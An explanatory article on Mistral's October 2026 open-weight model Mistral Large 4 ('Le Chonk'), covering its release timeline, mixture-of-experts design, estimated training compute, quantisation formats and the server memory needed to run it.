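# Mistral Large 4 ("Le Chonk"): the October 2026 open-weight release

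## What did Mistral release in October 2026?

Mistral Large 4 is an AI model from the French company Mistral AI. It takes in text and images and produces text, including code. On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a preview that developers could use over the internet while the model ran on Mistral's servers. On 29 October, it published the model as files that anyone may download and run. The nickname, Le Chonk, comes from a joke about a very large cat.

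Mistral is based in Paris. Arthur Mensch is chief executive, and co-founder Guillaume Lample is chief scientist. Mistral told Franzen (2026), for *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, that Lample's science team has grown from three researchers to roughly 300. The company sells access to models it hosts and helps businesses adapt models to their own work.

Mistral has also given models away for most of its history, though not always on the same terms. Its *Model weights*, a documentation page from 2025, lists more than a dozen downloadable models, starting with the small Mistral 7B. Most carry Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits almost any use. An earlier Mistral Large came with a research licence, and Mistral invited companies to buy separate permission for commercial use of such models.

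The best-known American models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are closed, which means customers can use them but cannot download them. The strongest downloadable models come from China, and Large 4 is often compared with those from DeepSeek, Zhipu (maker of the GLM models) and Moonshot (maker of Kimi).

### Parameters, tokens, weights, APIs and benchmarks

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside that function. During training, the developer repeatedly runs text through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. The word "weights" usually means all the parameters as saved in files, though strictly it means only those that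 multiply signals in the network. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model.

Software splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, before the model reads it. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Mistral priced the preview per million tokens, and charged more for the tokens the model writes than for those it reads.

Customers buy those tokens through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends text to Mistral's servers, which run the model and return the answer without giving the customer a copy of the model.

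A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Two are important to Mistral's case for Large 4. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models coding jobs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. FrontierCode 2.0, a private test run by the company Cognition, assesses the quality of the finished code and whether a software project's maintainer would accept the change. Scores depend on the test set-up as well as the model. For example, Franzen found that the public leaderboard for one coding benchmark showed different results from Mistral's chart because the leaderboard used each model's best published configuration.

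### What open weights allow

The most direct use of published weights is to run the model on one's own machines, though Large 4 needs data-centre hardware because it is far too big for an ordinary workstation. Nothing that users type then has to leave the building, which matters to organisations with legal or contractual limits on where data may go. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that tested Large 4 on the security analysis of source code, has some clients with strict rules on where their data may be stored. It gave the ability to keep data in-house as one of its reasons for interest, in a comment that Mistral published with the release.

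With the weights, outside researchers can also record the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence, change some of them, and see how this affects the output. They can repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model, which an API does not guarantee because the provider may change what runs behind it. The files do not include the training text, so nobody can use them to rebuild Large 4 or find out what text it was trained on. Mistral has promised a detailed technical report, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a German news report on the release.

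People can also modify the model. They can train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning, so that it learns a company's vocabulary or a specialised task. They can also compress it. For example, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* is a version that Unsloth, a company not involved in the original training, converted into the file format of llama.cpp. Llama.cpp is a free program for running language models on many kinds of computer.

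Mistral mainly emphasizes continuity of access. In its October preview post, it argued that a closed provider's refusals can block legitimate security research, and that losing a model in the middle of a cyberattack is itself a security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, described the pitch as aimed at businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. The argument is sound but limited, because a company that holds the model's files can keep a service running without anyone's permission but must pay to run it.

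An early example of such use was in mathematics. Maier (2026) reported in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Open Math OS, a workspace where mathematicians and AI agents share projects, had added Large 4 for approved teams by early November. The SAIR Foundation, which runs the workspace, builds it only on open models so that users can inspect and run the models and keep control of their data.

The licence lets people use, change and share the weights, but companies that sell access to hosted models need a separate agreement with Mistral. Because of this restriction, the model is not open source in the strict sense, and Maier and others prefer the narrower term "open weights".

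A company also cannot take back weights once it has published them. If a model is available only through an API, its developer can add filters, cut off a customer, replace the model or switch it off, but the developer has no such control over a copy on someone else's disk. Mistral could delete its page on Hugging Face, a website where developers commonly share models, but the copies people had already downloaded would remain, as would converted versions like Unsloth's. The licence also allows people to pass copies on if they include the licence notice.

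Mistral said at the release that it had seen signs since the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that it would tighten the safeguards over the coming months. KIberblick pointed out that people who run their own copy will get those changes only if they choose to install a newer version. Maier noted that they can also remove the safety training by fine-tuning the model.

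### From Large 3 to Le Chonk

The predecessor, Mistral Large 3, appeared in December 2025. NVIDIA's catalogue entry *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists it at 675 billion parameters. Mistral released it with three smaller models, all four under Apache 2.0, according to heise's *Mistral 3*. The company then released little in its largest size class for most of a year.

In June 2026, users of X and Reddit began posting about a Mistral model that did not exist, "Le Chaton Fat". The name mixes French and English to mean "the fat kitten", and presumably played on Le Chat ("the cat"), Mistral's chat assistant. The posts included fake benchmark charts that showed the model beating its American and Chinese rivals. Some versions of the joke claimed it had more than 30 trillion parameters, and others that it ran at "1,000 meows per second". Mensch wrote on X that the real name was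 "le gros chaton", the same phrase in correct French. A cartoon cat then appeared on the website of Vibe, Mistral's coding tool.

The joke reflected a real expectation. By July the technology press was writing about a large open model coming from Mistral, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who has a stake in the company, had helped spread the meme. Mistral kept the cat theme when it released the model. "Chonk" is internet slang for an exceptionally fat cat, and Mistral executives told Franzen that they chose the name as a nod to people who had hoped for a huge model. When Franzen asked whether Large 4 was in effect the model of the meme, Lample suggested that it could be seen as a first version of the idea, with larger models to follow.

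In a post on 6 October, Mistral introduced the model with the line "Unofficially ML4, very officially: le Chonk". That day, the public got access to the API preview through Mistral's developer platform, Mistral Studio. The model was still in training, and Mistral planned to use the preview period to finish its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

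Mistral gave a smaller group of cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with lighter moderation and stronger cyber functions, and asked them to probe it for weaknesses in real settings. Le Fil IA's *Mistral lance une préversion de son LLM frontière Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that these partners also received the weights of the preview. That claim warrants some caution because Le Fil IA is a French news service whose articles are written and published by AI agents without prior human review, and Mistral's own post mentions access for the partners but no files.

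### When could people download the weights?

Mistral released the weights on 29 October. This met the end-of-month deadline in its preview post but was two days later than the date it had apparently given journalists. Franzen gave that date as 27 October, as did Stanciuc (2026) in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*. Le Fil IA gave the 26th, which is probably a mistake, since two human reporters agree on the 27th and one of them had interviewed Lample.

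On 29 October Mistral announced that it was releasing the weights "today", and other accounts from the time agree. At 1 p.m. that day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the new version was on Hugging Face, and treated the compressed version as a second item. Hugging Face published merve's welcome post, *Welcome Le Chonk* (2026), the same day. On the 30th, KIberblick linked to the full model's page and licence, dated the upload to the 29th, and also described the compressed version as an extra. Maier, writing eleven days after the release, also dated it to the 29th.

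These reports do not give an upload time for each file, so a gap of some hours between the compressed version and the full one remains possible. For anyone who wanted to use the model, the practical position was this:

| Date | What was available | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 October 2026 | The preview, through Mistral's API | Any developer |
| 6 October until the release | A version with lighter moderation and more cyber functions, possibly with weights | Partners and authorities that Mistral selected |
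| 29 October 2026 | Weights of the final release, full and compressed | Anyone, under Mistral's licence |

The weights published on October 29 are those of the further-trained model, not the one developers had been testing since October 6, so scores from the first three weeks are for a different set of weights. The full version is named Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B on Hugging Face, for its one trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones. Mistral usually gives the active count as 49 billion, using a slightly narrower definition.

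Mistral Large 4 remained available through hosted services as well as by download. KIberblick listed Mistral's own API, the model marketplace OpenRouter, an Nvidia service and Microsoft Foundry, so developers without a data centre could use the final release and pay by the token.

### What Mistral says about the model

Mistral's main claim is that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for coding and one of the most capable open models overall. It says the model beats other open models on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, and matches the best open rival on a third coding measure while using far fewer tokens. Mistral also presents Large 4 as a tool for security defenders that can find, reproduce and repair software flaws without the refusals that make some closed models useless for this work. It says the model still refuses malicious requests more often than any other open model it measured.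 Mistral says it trained the model from scratch in its own European data centres, and offers it as a basis for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that an organisation or state can own, adapt and control for itself. It also describes Large 4 as well ahead of any other open-weight model from Europe or the United States, a comparison that excludes Chinese models. The company expects further improvement from the same methods, and reports that the gains from reinforcement learning show no sign of levelling off.

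## How is the model built, and how was it trained?

Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small fraction of its parameters to process each token.

### One token through a layer

The network first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it a little. A typical layer has two parts. The first, attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" reflects whether "river" or "loan" came before it. The second, the feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately, and in large models it holds most of the parameters.

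A mixture of experts replaces the single large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts. Maier gives Large 4's layout as 128 experts, of which each token goes through four, plus one shared expert that processes every token. A small component called the router computes a score for each of the 128 experts from the token's vector. It keeps the four highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to one. In the usual form, the calculation is:

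gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + e^(s₄))

y = S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + g₃E₃(x) + g₄E₄(x)

Here x is the input vector, sᵢ is the score of a chosen expert, gᵢ is its weight and Eᵢ(x) is its output. S(x) is the output of the shared expert. The network adds the result, y, to x and passes the sum to the next layer. Some models compute the weights from all 128 scores before they drop the lowest 124.

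Suppose the four highest scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Each expert returns a vector with thousands of numbers, but following one of those numbers is enough to see how the sum works. All the values here are invented:

| Expert | Score s | e^s | Weight g | Output | Weight × output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No. 17 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.455 | 0.80 | 0.364 |
| No. 42 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.276 | −0.40 | −0.110 |
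| No. 88 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.167 | 1.20 | 0.201 |
| No. 101 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.102 | 0.50 | 0.051 |

The last column adds up to about 0.51. If the shared expert returns 0.30, the layer's output for this number is about 0.81. The other 124 experts compute nothing for this token. Each token gets its own scores, and gets new ones in the next layer.

With 128 experts, there are about 10.7 million possible sets of four in each layer. Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral's first mixture-of-experts model, used two of eight, which allows 28 pairs. Mistral calls the Large 4 design "granular" in its documentation, the usual term for a network with many small experts instead of a few large ones.

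Training adjusts the router and the experts together. Developers don't assign each expert a subject, and the resulting division of work may not match any category a person would recognise. They have to stop the router from sending nearly every token to the same few experts, because the rest would then learn very little. They commonly do this by penalising or correcting uneven use.

Mistral has used this layout before. ApX, a website that collects model specifications, also lists 128 experts for Large 3, with four chosen and one shared. The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight* reports 128 experts with four active in Small 4, a much smaller model with 119 billion parameters.

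### The specification

| Feature | Mistral Large 4 |
| --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 1.05 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 49 billion, or 52 billion with the embedding and output layers |
| Experts | 128, of which 4 process each token, plus 1 shared |
| Vision encoder | 1.6 billion parameters |
| Input | Text and images |
| Output | Text, including code |
| Maximum context | 1 million tokens (1,048,576) |

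Maier explains that the model has 49 billion active parameters without the embedding and output layers and 52 billion with them. Stanciuc uses the larger figure. The embedding layer is the table in which the network looks up each token's first vector. The output layer turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses these scores to pick the next token.

The context is everything the model can take into account at once, including the user's documents, the conversation so far and the model's own reasoning. Mistral's documentation gives the maximum as "1M" tokens. The exact figure, 1,048,576, follows from the convention of counting in powers of two. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the older model's description on Hugging Face, uses the same convention. It gives the context as 256k and sets the software limit to 262,144, or 2 to the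 power of 18. Large 4's limit is four times that, or very roughly 750,000 English words.

The vision encoder is a separate network that turns an image into vectors, which the language model processes along with those for the text. It is smaller than Large 3's encoder, which had 2.5 billion parameters, but there is no sign that vision suffered. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the preview beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 42% to 41% on Dense200, a test of finding objects in images. Maier rightly thinks a one-point margin means little.

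Mistral's documentation page omits the number of layers and the type of attention, but the download includes both because software needs them to run the weights. For Large 3, ApX lists 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers, and a "latent dimension" of 512 for attention. The latent dimension suggests that Large 3 saves memory by storing a compressed record of each earlier token.

### What sparsity saves

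Large 4 uses 49 billion of its 1,050 billion parameters on each token, or about 4.7%. The router picks only 4 of 128 experts, or 3.1%, so some other parts of the network must run on every token. If A is the number of parameters that always run and E is the number in the 128 routed experts, then A + E = 1,050 billion and A + E/32 = 49 billion. This gives an estimate of about 1,033 billion parameters in the routed experts and 17 billion in everything else, including attention and the shared experts. Each token uses those 17 billion plus about 32 billion from its four routed experts. The estimate ignores small differences in what the two published totals include.

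Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, which comes to about 98 billion operations for Large 4. A dense model of the same size, which would use all its parameters for every token, would need 2.1 trillion, or 21 times as many. Large 4 therefore needs less computation in both training and use. Franzen places it in a wider trend among very large open models, whose developers keep raising the total parameter count while using a small fraction of the parameters for each token.

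Sparsity does not reduce the memory needed to hold the model. The next token may use any of the experts, so all 1.05 trillion parameters have to stay in fast memory, usually spread over several chips. The chips must then send vectors to one another, because a token's four experts may be on different chips.

Busy servers also lose part of the advantage because they usually process tokens from many users together, and the router selects experts separately for each token. If the selections were spread evenly, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in a layer. The arithmetic per token stays low, but the chips must read nearly all the weights from memory for each batch.

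Long documents take a lot of computation for a different reason. The figure of two operations per parameter leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the context and doesn't depend on the experts. ApX lists Large 3 as having 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads of 128 numbers, so comparing a token with each earlier one takes about 4 million operations. At roughly 20,000 tokens of context, these comparisons would take as many operations as all the work done with the parameters, and Large 4 accepts fifty times as much text.

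### Pretraining

Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. It trained the model "from scratch", starting with random parameters rather than an existing model. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text.

Reports differ on the number of chips. Franzen gives 4,000 GPUs, probably rounded from 3,800, and a training time of roughly two months. Deutscher reads the 3,800 as Grace Blackwell units that each combine two GPUs with a central processor, which would make 7,600 GPUs. This is possible, since Nvidia does sell such units, but the lower count is more likely because Mistral counts "GPUs" in its post and Franzen's number fits that.

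Mistral says a significant share of the training text was multilingual and covered more than 160 languages, including all the official languages of the European Union. The company's documentation for the final release calls the model natively fluent in all of them, which is a much stronger claim, since a language can appear in the training data without the model learning to write it well. The page for Unsloth's converted version lists 39 languages.

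### How much computing did it take?

Mistral has given no total for training compute, but the number of chips and the training time allow a rough estimate. Running 3,800 GPUs continuously for 60 days would take about 5.5 million GPU-hours. Converting this to a number of operations also requires the speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in training.

The central estimate here assumes 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU, which is about the rated speed of this kind of chip in 16-bit arithmetic. It also assumes that Mistral got 35% of that speed in practice. Training never reaches the full rate because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and a mixture of experts adds to the traffic between them. The calculation is then:

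5.5 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

Other assumptions change the answer as follows, with 60 days in every case:

| GPUs | Share of rated speed | GPU-hours | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,800 | 20% | 5.5 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 3,800 | 35% | 5.5 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3,800 | 50% | 5.5 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 4,000 (Franzen) | 35% | 5.8 million | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
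| 7,600 (Deutscher's reading) | 35% | 10.9 million | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

The total could be up to twice as high if Mistral trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips run at double the speed. It would be lower if the two months included pauses, failed runs or other work.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With 49 billion active parameters, the estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations implies about 59 trillion tokens of training text, and the lowest estimate in the table implies about 34 trillion. If Mistral publishes the number of tokens, the same calculation will give a much better estimate of the computing used.

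The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers of such models have extra duties. Large 4's training probably exceeded that threshold, though the lowest estimate is almost exactly 10²⁵.

Mistral says it used a modest amount of hardware compared with what the large American laboratories have. That is plausible, but Franzen points out that competitors do not publish their training compute on a common basis, so outsiders cannot compare Mistral's efficiency with theirs.

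### Learning from attempts

After pretraining, Mistral used reinforcement learning, in which each attempt at a task is called a rollout. Deutscher reports that Mistral's software can run tens of thousands of rollouts at once and builds them from ready-made parts, including a search engine, tests that check the result, and isolated environments where the model can run code.

The rollouts produced 33 billion tokens a day, and Mistral used just under half of them to train the model. The rollouts and the training ran independently, so one slow task did not hold up the rest. The usual drawback is that some rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained.

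Generating 33 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, and training on half of them takes about 5 × 10²¹. A month at that rate would add only 1% to 2% to the central estimate for pretraining compute. The share of chip time would be considerably larger, because models generate tokens one at a time, which uses GPUs much less efficiently than reading text in bulk.

Mistral says it trained the model with the same training and reinforcement learning environment that it sells to customers as Mistral Forge. It also says it worked on the training with companies in finance, engineering, pharmaceuticals and other industries, which could mean they supplied data, tasks or only advice.

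### Compared with Large 3

Mistral kept the basic design of its previous flagship, Large 3, but made the new model larger and sparser. The figures for Large 3 come from its model description and its announcement, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), and the figures for its experts come from ApX.

| | Large 3 | Large 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 675 billion | 1,050 billion |
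| Active parameters | 41 billion | 49 billion |
| Active share | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Experts | 4 of 128, plus 1 shared | 4 of 128, plus 1 shared |
| Vision encoder | 2.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Maximum context | 262,144 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Training hardware | 3,000 H200 GPUs | 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs |

The total parameter count grew by 56% from Large 3, and the active count by only 20%. The active counts may not be strictly comparable, because Large 3's 41 billion includes the whole vision encoder, according to NVIDIA's catalogue, and the encoder isn't used when the input is only text. The language model alone uses 39 billion parameters per token.

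Nearly all the added parameters went into the experts. The calculation that gave 1,033 billion parameters for Large 4's routed experts gives about 654 billion for Large 3's. The dimensions that ApX lists for Large 3's experts give the same number if 58 of its 61 layers use experts and the other three have an ordinary feed-forward network. Since the number of experts did not change, Large 4 must have bigger experts, more layers, or both.

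The training hardware grew by a larger factor than the model did. An H200, from Nvidia's previous generation, is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster for Large 4 had about three times the combined speed of the one for Large 3. The total computing used to train the two models cannot be compared without the length of Large 3's training run.

Mistral AI described Large 3 as "not a dedicated reasoning model" and warned that dedicated reasoning models could beat it on strict reasoning tasks. Large 4 is a hybrid that can answer quickly or reason at length first, depending on the setting. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), the older model's documentation page, gives 31 October 2026 as the model's deprecation date and directs new users to Large 4.

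### What Mistral has kept to itself

The largest gap in Mistral's disclosures is the training data. Mistral has named the languages in general terms but has not listed the sources of the text. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of it was code, how much came from books or the open web, or whether it included questions from the benchmarks on which Mistral reports scores. In its preview post, Mistral promised to share more about the architecture and post-training, but not about the data.

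The release post says the model has a "clear lineage from inception to release". Researchers can partly check that claim by comparing the weights with those of other open models and looking for signs of copying. The weights are much less useful for tracing the training text. Many developers train on text written by other AI models, and a company that does this can still truthfully say it trained its model from scratch. It is not publicly known whether Mistral trained on such text.

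## What hardware does it take to run the model yourself?

Memory is the main constraint for every version of Large 4. The full version needs a server with eight of the newest data-centre GPUs, and Mistral's compressed version can run on four. Smaller versions from other developers fit on an expensive desktop computer but are less faithful to the original.

### Why every expert has to be in memory

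The router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory. An operator could leave the experts on disk and load only the chosen ones, but this would be extremely slow. The routed experts for one token hold about 32 billion parameters, or 32 GB at one byte each. A fast solid-state drive reads roughly 10 GB per second, so loading them could take three seconds per token, and a 1,000-token answer would take most of an hour. Nvidia's B200, a current data-centre GPU, reads its own memory at about 8,000 GB per second and would need four milliseconds to read the same 32 GB.

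The memory for the weights follows from a simple formula:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Bits per parameter | Calculation for Large 4 | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.05 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 | 2.1 TB |
| 8 | 1.05 trillion × 8 ÷ 8 | 1.05 TB |
| 4 | 1.05 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 | 525 GB |

Mistral's main release uses an 8-bit format called FP8. Its files take up 1.06 TB, according to *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026), a hardware guide from the technology site Digital Matters. The developers of llama.cpp also made a 16-bit version that takes up 2.1 TB, but they converted it from the 8-bit version, so it is no more accurate.

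### Quantisation and NVFP4

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, which requires rounding it. Four bits allow only 16 codes. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Real weights are usually far smaller than the nonzero values, and their typical size varies across the network. NVFP4 therefore divides the weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own 8-bit scaling factor.

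Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.030. A scaling factor of 0.005 turns it into 6, the largest value the format allows. The other weights in the block use the same factor (all the values are invented):

| Original weight | Divided by 0.005 | Nearest allowed value | Weight after rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.030 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.030 |
| 0.024 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.020 |
| −0.011 | −2.2 | −2 | −0.010 |
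| 0.0017 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |

Some of these errors are large, but they go in both directions and partly cancel when the network adds up thousands of products. Small blocks also limit the damage from an unusually large weight, because it forces a coarse scale on only 15 others.

NVFP4 stores each block of 16 weights as 4-bit values with one 8-bit scaling factor, so the average is 4.5 bits per parameter. At that rate, Large 4 would take 591 GB. Mistral's NVFP4 files are slightly larger, at 610 GB, because only the experts are in NVFP4 and the other layers are 8-bit.

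Mistral reports that the NVFP4 version loses no accuracy compared with the 8-bit version on the tests it lists. For Large 3, the guide from vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, recommends the 8-bit version for contexts above 64,000 tokens because the NVFP4 version performed worse there. It also warns of slightly weaker results on images, since the NVFP4 version was calibrated mainly on text. Large 4 may or may not have the same weaknesses, so users with long documents have reason to run their own tests.

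### Are four GPUs enough?

Mistral's compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 GPUs, Stanciuc reported on the day of the release. The memory sizes of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, 1,440 GB with B200s and 2.1 TB with B300s, make it possible to check this:

| | Four B200s | Four B300s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total memory | 720 GB | 1,050 GB |
| NVFP4 weights | 610 GB | 610 GB |
| Left over | 110 GB | 440 GB |

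The weights fit in both cases, but four B200s leave little memory to spare. With Large 3 in NVFP4, the same four cards would have had about 340 GB left over. The software also needs some working space, and a common precaution is to let it use only part of each card's memory. Hugging Face's example settings for the NVFP4 version, as summarised in CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026), set the limit at 85%. That would be 612 GB on four B200s, almost exactly what the weights take.

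The real margin is probably somewhat larger, because chip makers usually count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than the gigabyte used for file sizes. That would add around 50 GB across four B200s. Even so, an operator would probably have to raise the 85% limit and accept shorter contexts or fewer users. Hugging Face's example uses eight GPUs, as does the B200 server that vLLM's developers have verified. Four B300s would leave much more memory to spare than four B200s.

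### The context cache

Most of the leftover memory goes to the context cache, usually called the KV cache, for "keys and values". When the model processes a token, each layer's attention computes a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which is the information passed on to them. The software stores both so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

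The cache grows with every token in the context, and each conversation needs its own. If Large 4 compresses its cache the same way as Large 3, we can roughly estimate the size from Large 3's dimensions. With 61 layers, 512 numbers per layer and two bytes per number, each token takes 61 × 512 × 2 = 62,464 bytes, or about 62 kilobytes.

| Use | Estimated cache |
| --- | --- |
| One conversation of 10,000 tokens | 0.6 GB |
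| One conversation of 131,072 tokens | 8 GB |
| 16 conversations of 131,072 tokens | 131 GB |
| One conversation of 1,048,576 tokens | 66 GB |
| 16 conversations of 1,048,576 tokens | 1,048 GB |

By this estimate, the cache for 16 users who each fill the maximum context takes about as much memory as the 8-bit weights. Four B200s could hold perhaps one conversation of that length. The cache would take more memory if Large 4 has more layers than Large 3, and about half as much if the operator stores it in 8 bits, which usually reduces accuracy only slightly.

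Compression greatly reduces the memory needed for the attention cache. If Large 3 stored full keys and values for all 128 of its attention heads, each token would take about 4 MB, and a million tokens would take more than 4 TB. *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes running a much smaller Mistral model on a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory. The user had to switch off compressed attention to get the model working, and the larger cache then limited the context to 40,000 tokens.

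Operators therefore often set a lower context limit than the model allows. Hugging Face's example for Large 4 limits context to 131,072 tokens and handles at most 16 requests at once. It also splits the cache across the GPUs, since each card might otherwise hold its own copy. When requests begin with the same text, it reuses the cache, which helps with coding agents because they repeatedly send the same instructions and files.

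### Which servers can hold it?

Anyone who wants the full 8-bit version needs more than 1.06 TB of GPU memory plus room for the cache. Digital Matters compared common eight-GPU servers with the set-ups that the developers of vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, have verified:

| Eight-GPU server | Total memory | Verified set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,128 GB | 8-bit version on two servers |
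| Nvidia B200 | 1,440 GB | NVFP4 version on one server |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.1 TB | 8-bit version on one server |
| AMD MI350X | Up to 2.3 TB | 8-bit version on one server |

The 8-bit weights barely fit on one H200 server, leaving only about 68 GB across eight cards for the cache and everything else. They should fit on one B200 server with about 380 GB to spare.

H200s may still be able to run the NVFP4 version, although they have no built-in support for 4-bit arithmetic. On older Nvidia chips, vLLM can run the 4-bit version of Large 3 by expanding the weights as it uses them, which saves memory and is about as fast as running the 8-bit version. If the same method works for Large 4, one H200 server would have plenty of memory. Four H200s, which some Hacker News users asked about, would not be enough for NVFP4 because they have only 564 GB in total.

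For AMD's chips, the vLLM guide lists a separate 4-bit version of about 578 GB. It uses MXFP4, a similar format that shares each scaling factor among 32 weights instead of 16.

### Unsloth's smaller versions

Unsloth has compressed the model much further. Unsloth labels its versions by bits, but the labels are approximate because it stores some parts of the network more precisely than others. Dividing the file sizes by the number of parameters gives the true averages:

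| Version | File size | Average bits per parameter | Recommended memory | Top-1 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 1.8 | 256–270 GB | 90.6% |
| 2-bit | 378 GB | 2.9 | 310–390 GB | 95.6% |
| 3-bit | 493 GB | 3.8 | 435–500 GB | 96.6% |
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 4.6 | 630 GB | 97.8% |
| 8-bit | 1,115 GB | 8.5 | 1.2 TB | Not given |

The table lists one file for each label, but the memory ranges cover several files. Unsloth gives the smallest file as 223 GB in one place. This is probably a mistake, because its own table and Digital Matters both list 233 GB.

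The 2-bit version looks like a good compromise. It takes 145 GB more than the 1-bit version and cuts the disagreement with the full model from 9.4% to 4.4%. The 4-bit version takes another 227 GB and halves the disagreement again. Beyond that the gains are tiny. Unsloth's 6-bit version takes 106 GB more than its 5-bit version and raises agreement from 98.5% to 98.6%.

### What top-1 agreement measures

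Top-1 agreement is the share of positions in a text at which the full model and the compressed one rank the same token as most likely to come next. Unsloth averaged its results over several kinds of text, including code, tool use and long records of agents at work.

Unsloth says the 1-bit version retains 91% of "top-1 accuracy". This score compares the 1-bit version with the full model rather than with correct answers, so the 1-bit version could solve more or less than 91% of the tasks that the full model solves.

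It could be higher because many disagreements are harmless. If the full model ranks "big" slightly above "large" and the compressed one ranks "large" first, the score drops but the answer is just as good. With Mistral's recommended settings, the model also picks partly at random among likely tokens, so even the full model often writes something other than the token it ranks highest.

However, much of any text is easy to predict, such as the end of a long word or a closing bracket. Both models will agree on those tokens, which raises the average and can hide disagreement at the few points where the choice matters, such as a digit or variable name that would break a program if it were wrong. Errors can also build up over a long task, because each new token depends on the model's earlier output. Unsloth's test seems to have used prepared text, so a mistake at one position would not have affected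 the next.

Unsloth's second measure, KL divergence, compares all the probabilities instead of only the first choice, and is zero when two models give identical predictions. The mean is 0.126 for the 1-bit version, 0.030 for the 2-bit and 0.007 for the 4-bit, so the smallest version is considerably further from the original than the agreement scores suggest. For someone choosing a version for coding, scores on a benchmark such as Terminal-Bench would be more useful than either measure.

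### Serving software

The main choices for shared servers are vLLM and SGLang. Both are free and can split the model across GPUs and process requests from many users together. Mistral also points customers to NVIDIA NIM, a packaged service for Nvidia hardware. The vLLM server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a company can often switch an application to its own copy of the model by changing the address and the model name.

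An operator running the model in vLLM has to switch on the parsers that recognise Mistral's format for reasoning and tool requests. CodeReport Global warns that without the right parsers, the model may chat normally while an agent's tool calls fail.

The usual choice on a personal machine is llama.cpp, in a recent version that supports Large 4. It can split the model between GPU memory and the computer's ordinary memory, so Unsloth counts the two together in its requirements. Unsloth's desktop application runs on macOS, Windows and Linux and offers the same versions of the model with less typing. Unsloth's download page also has instructions for Transformers, a Python library popular with researchers.

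### How fast is it, and who can run it?

Guides to self-hosting focus on memory, and speed depends heavily on the set-up. Digital Matters gives 17,000 output tokens per second as the rate at which renting an eight-GPU server would cost no more than using Mistral's API, but this is not a measured speed.

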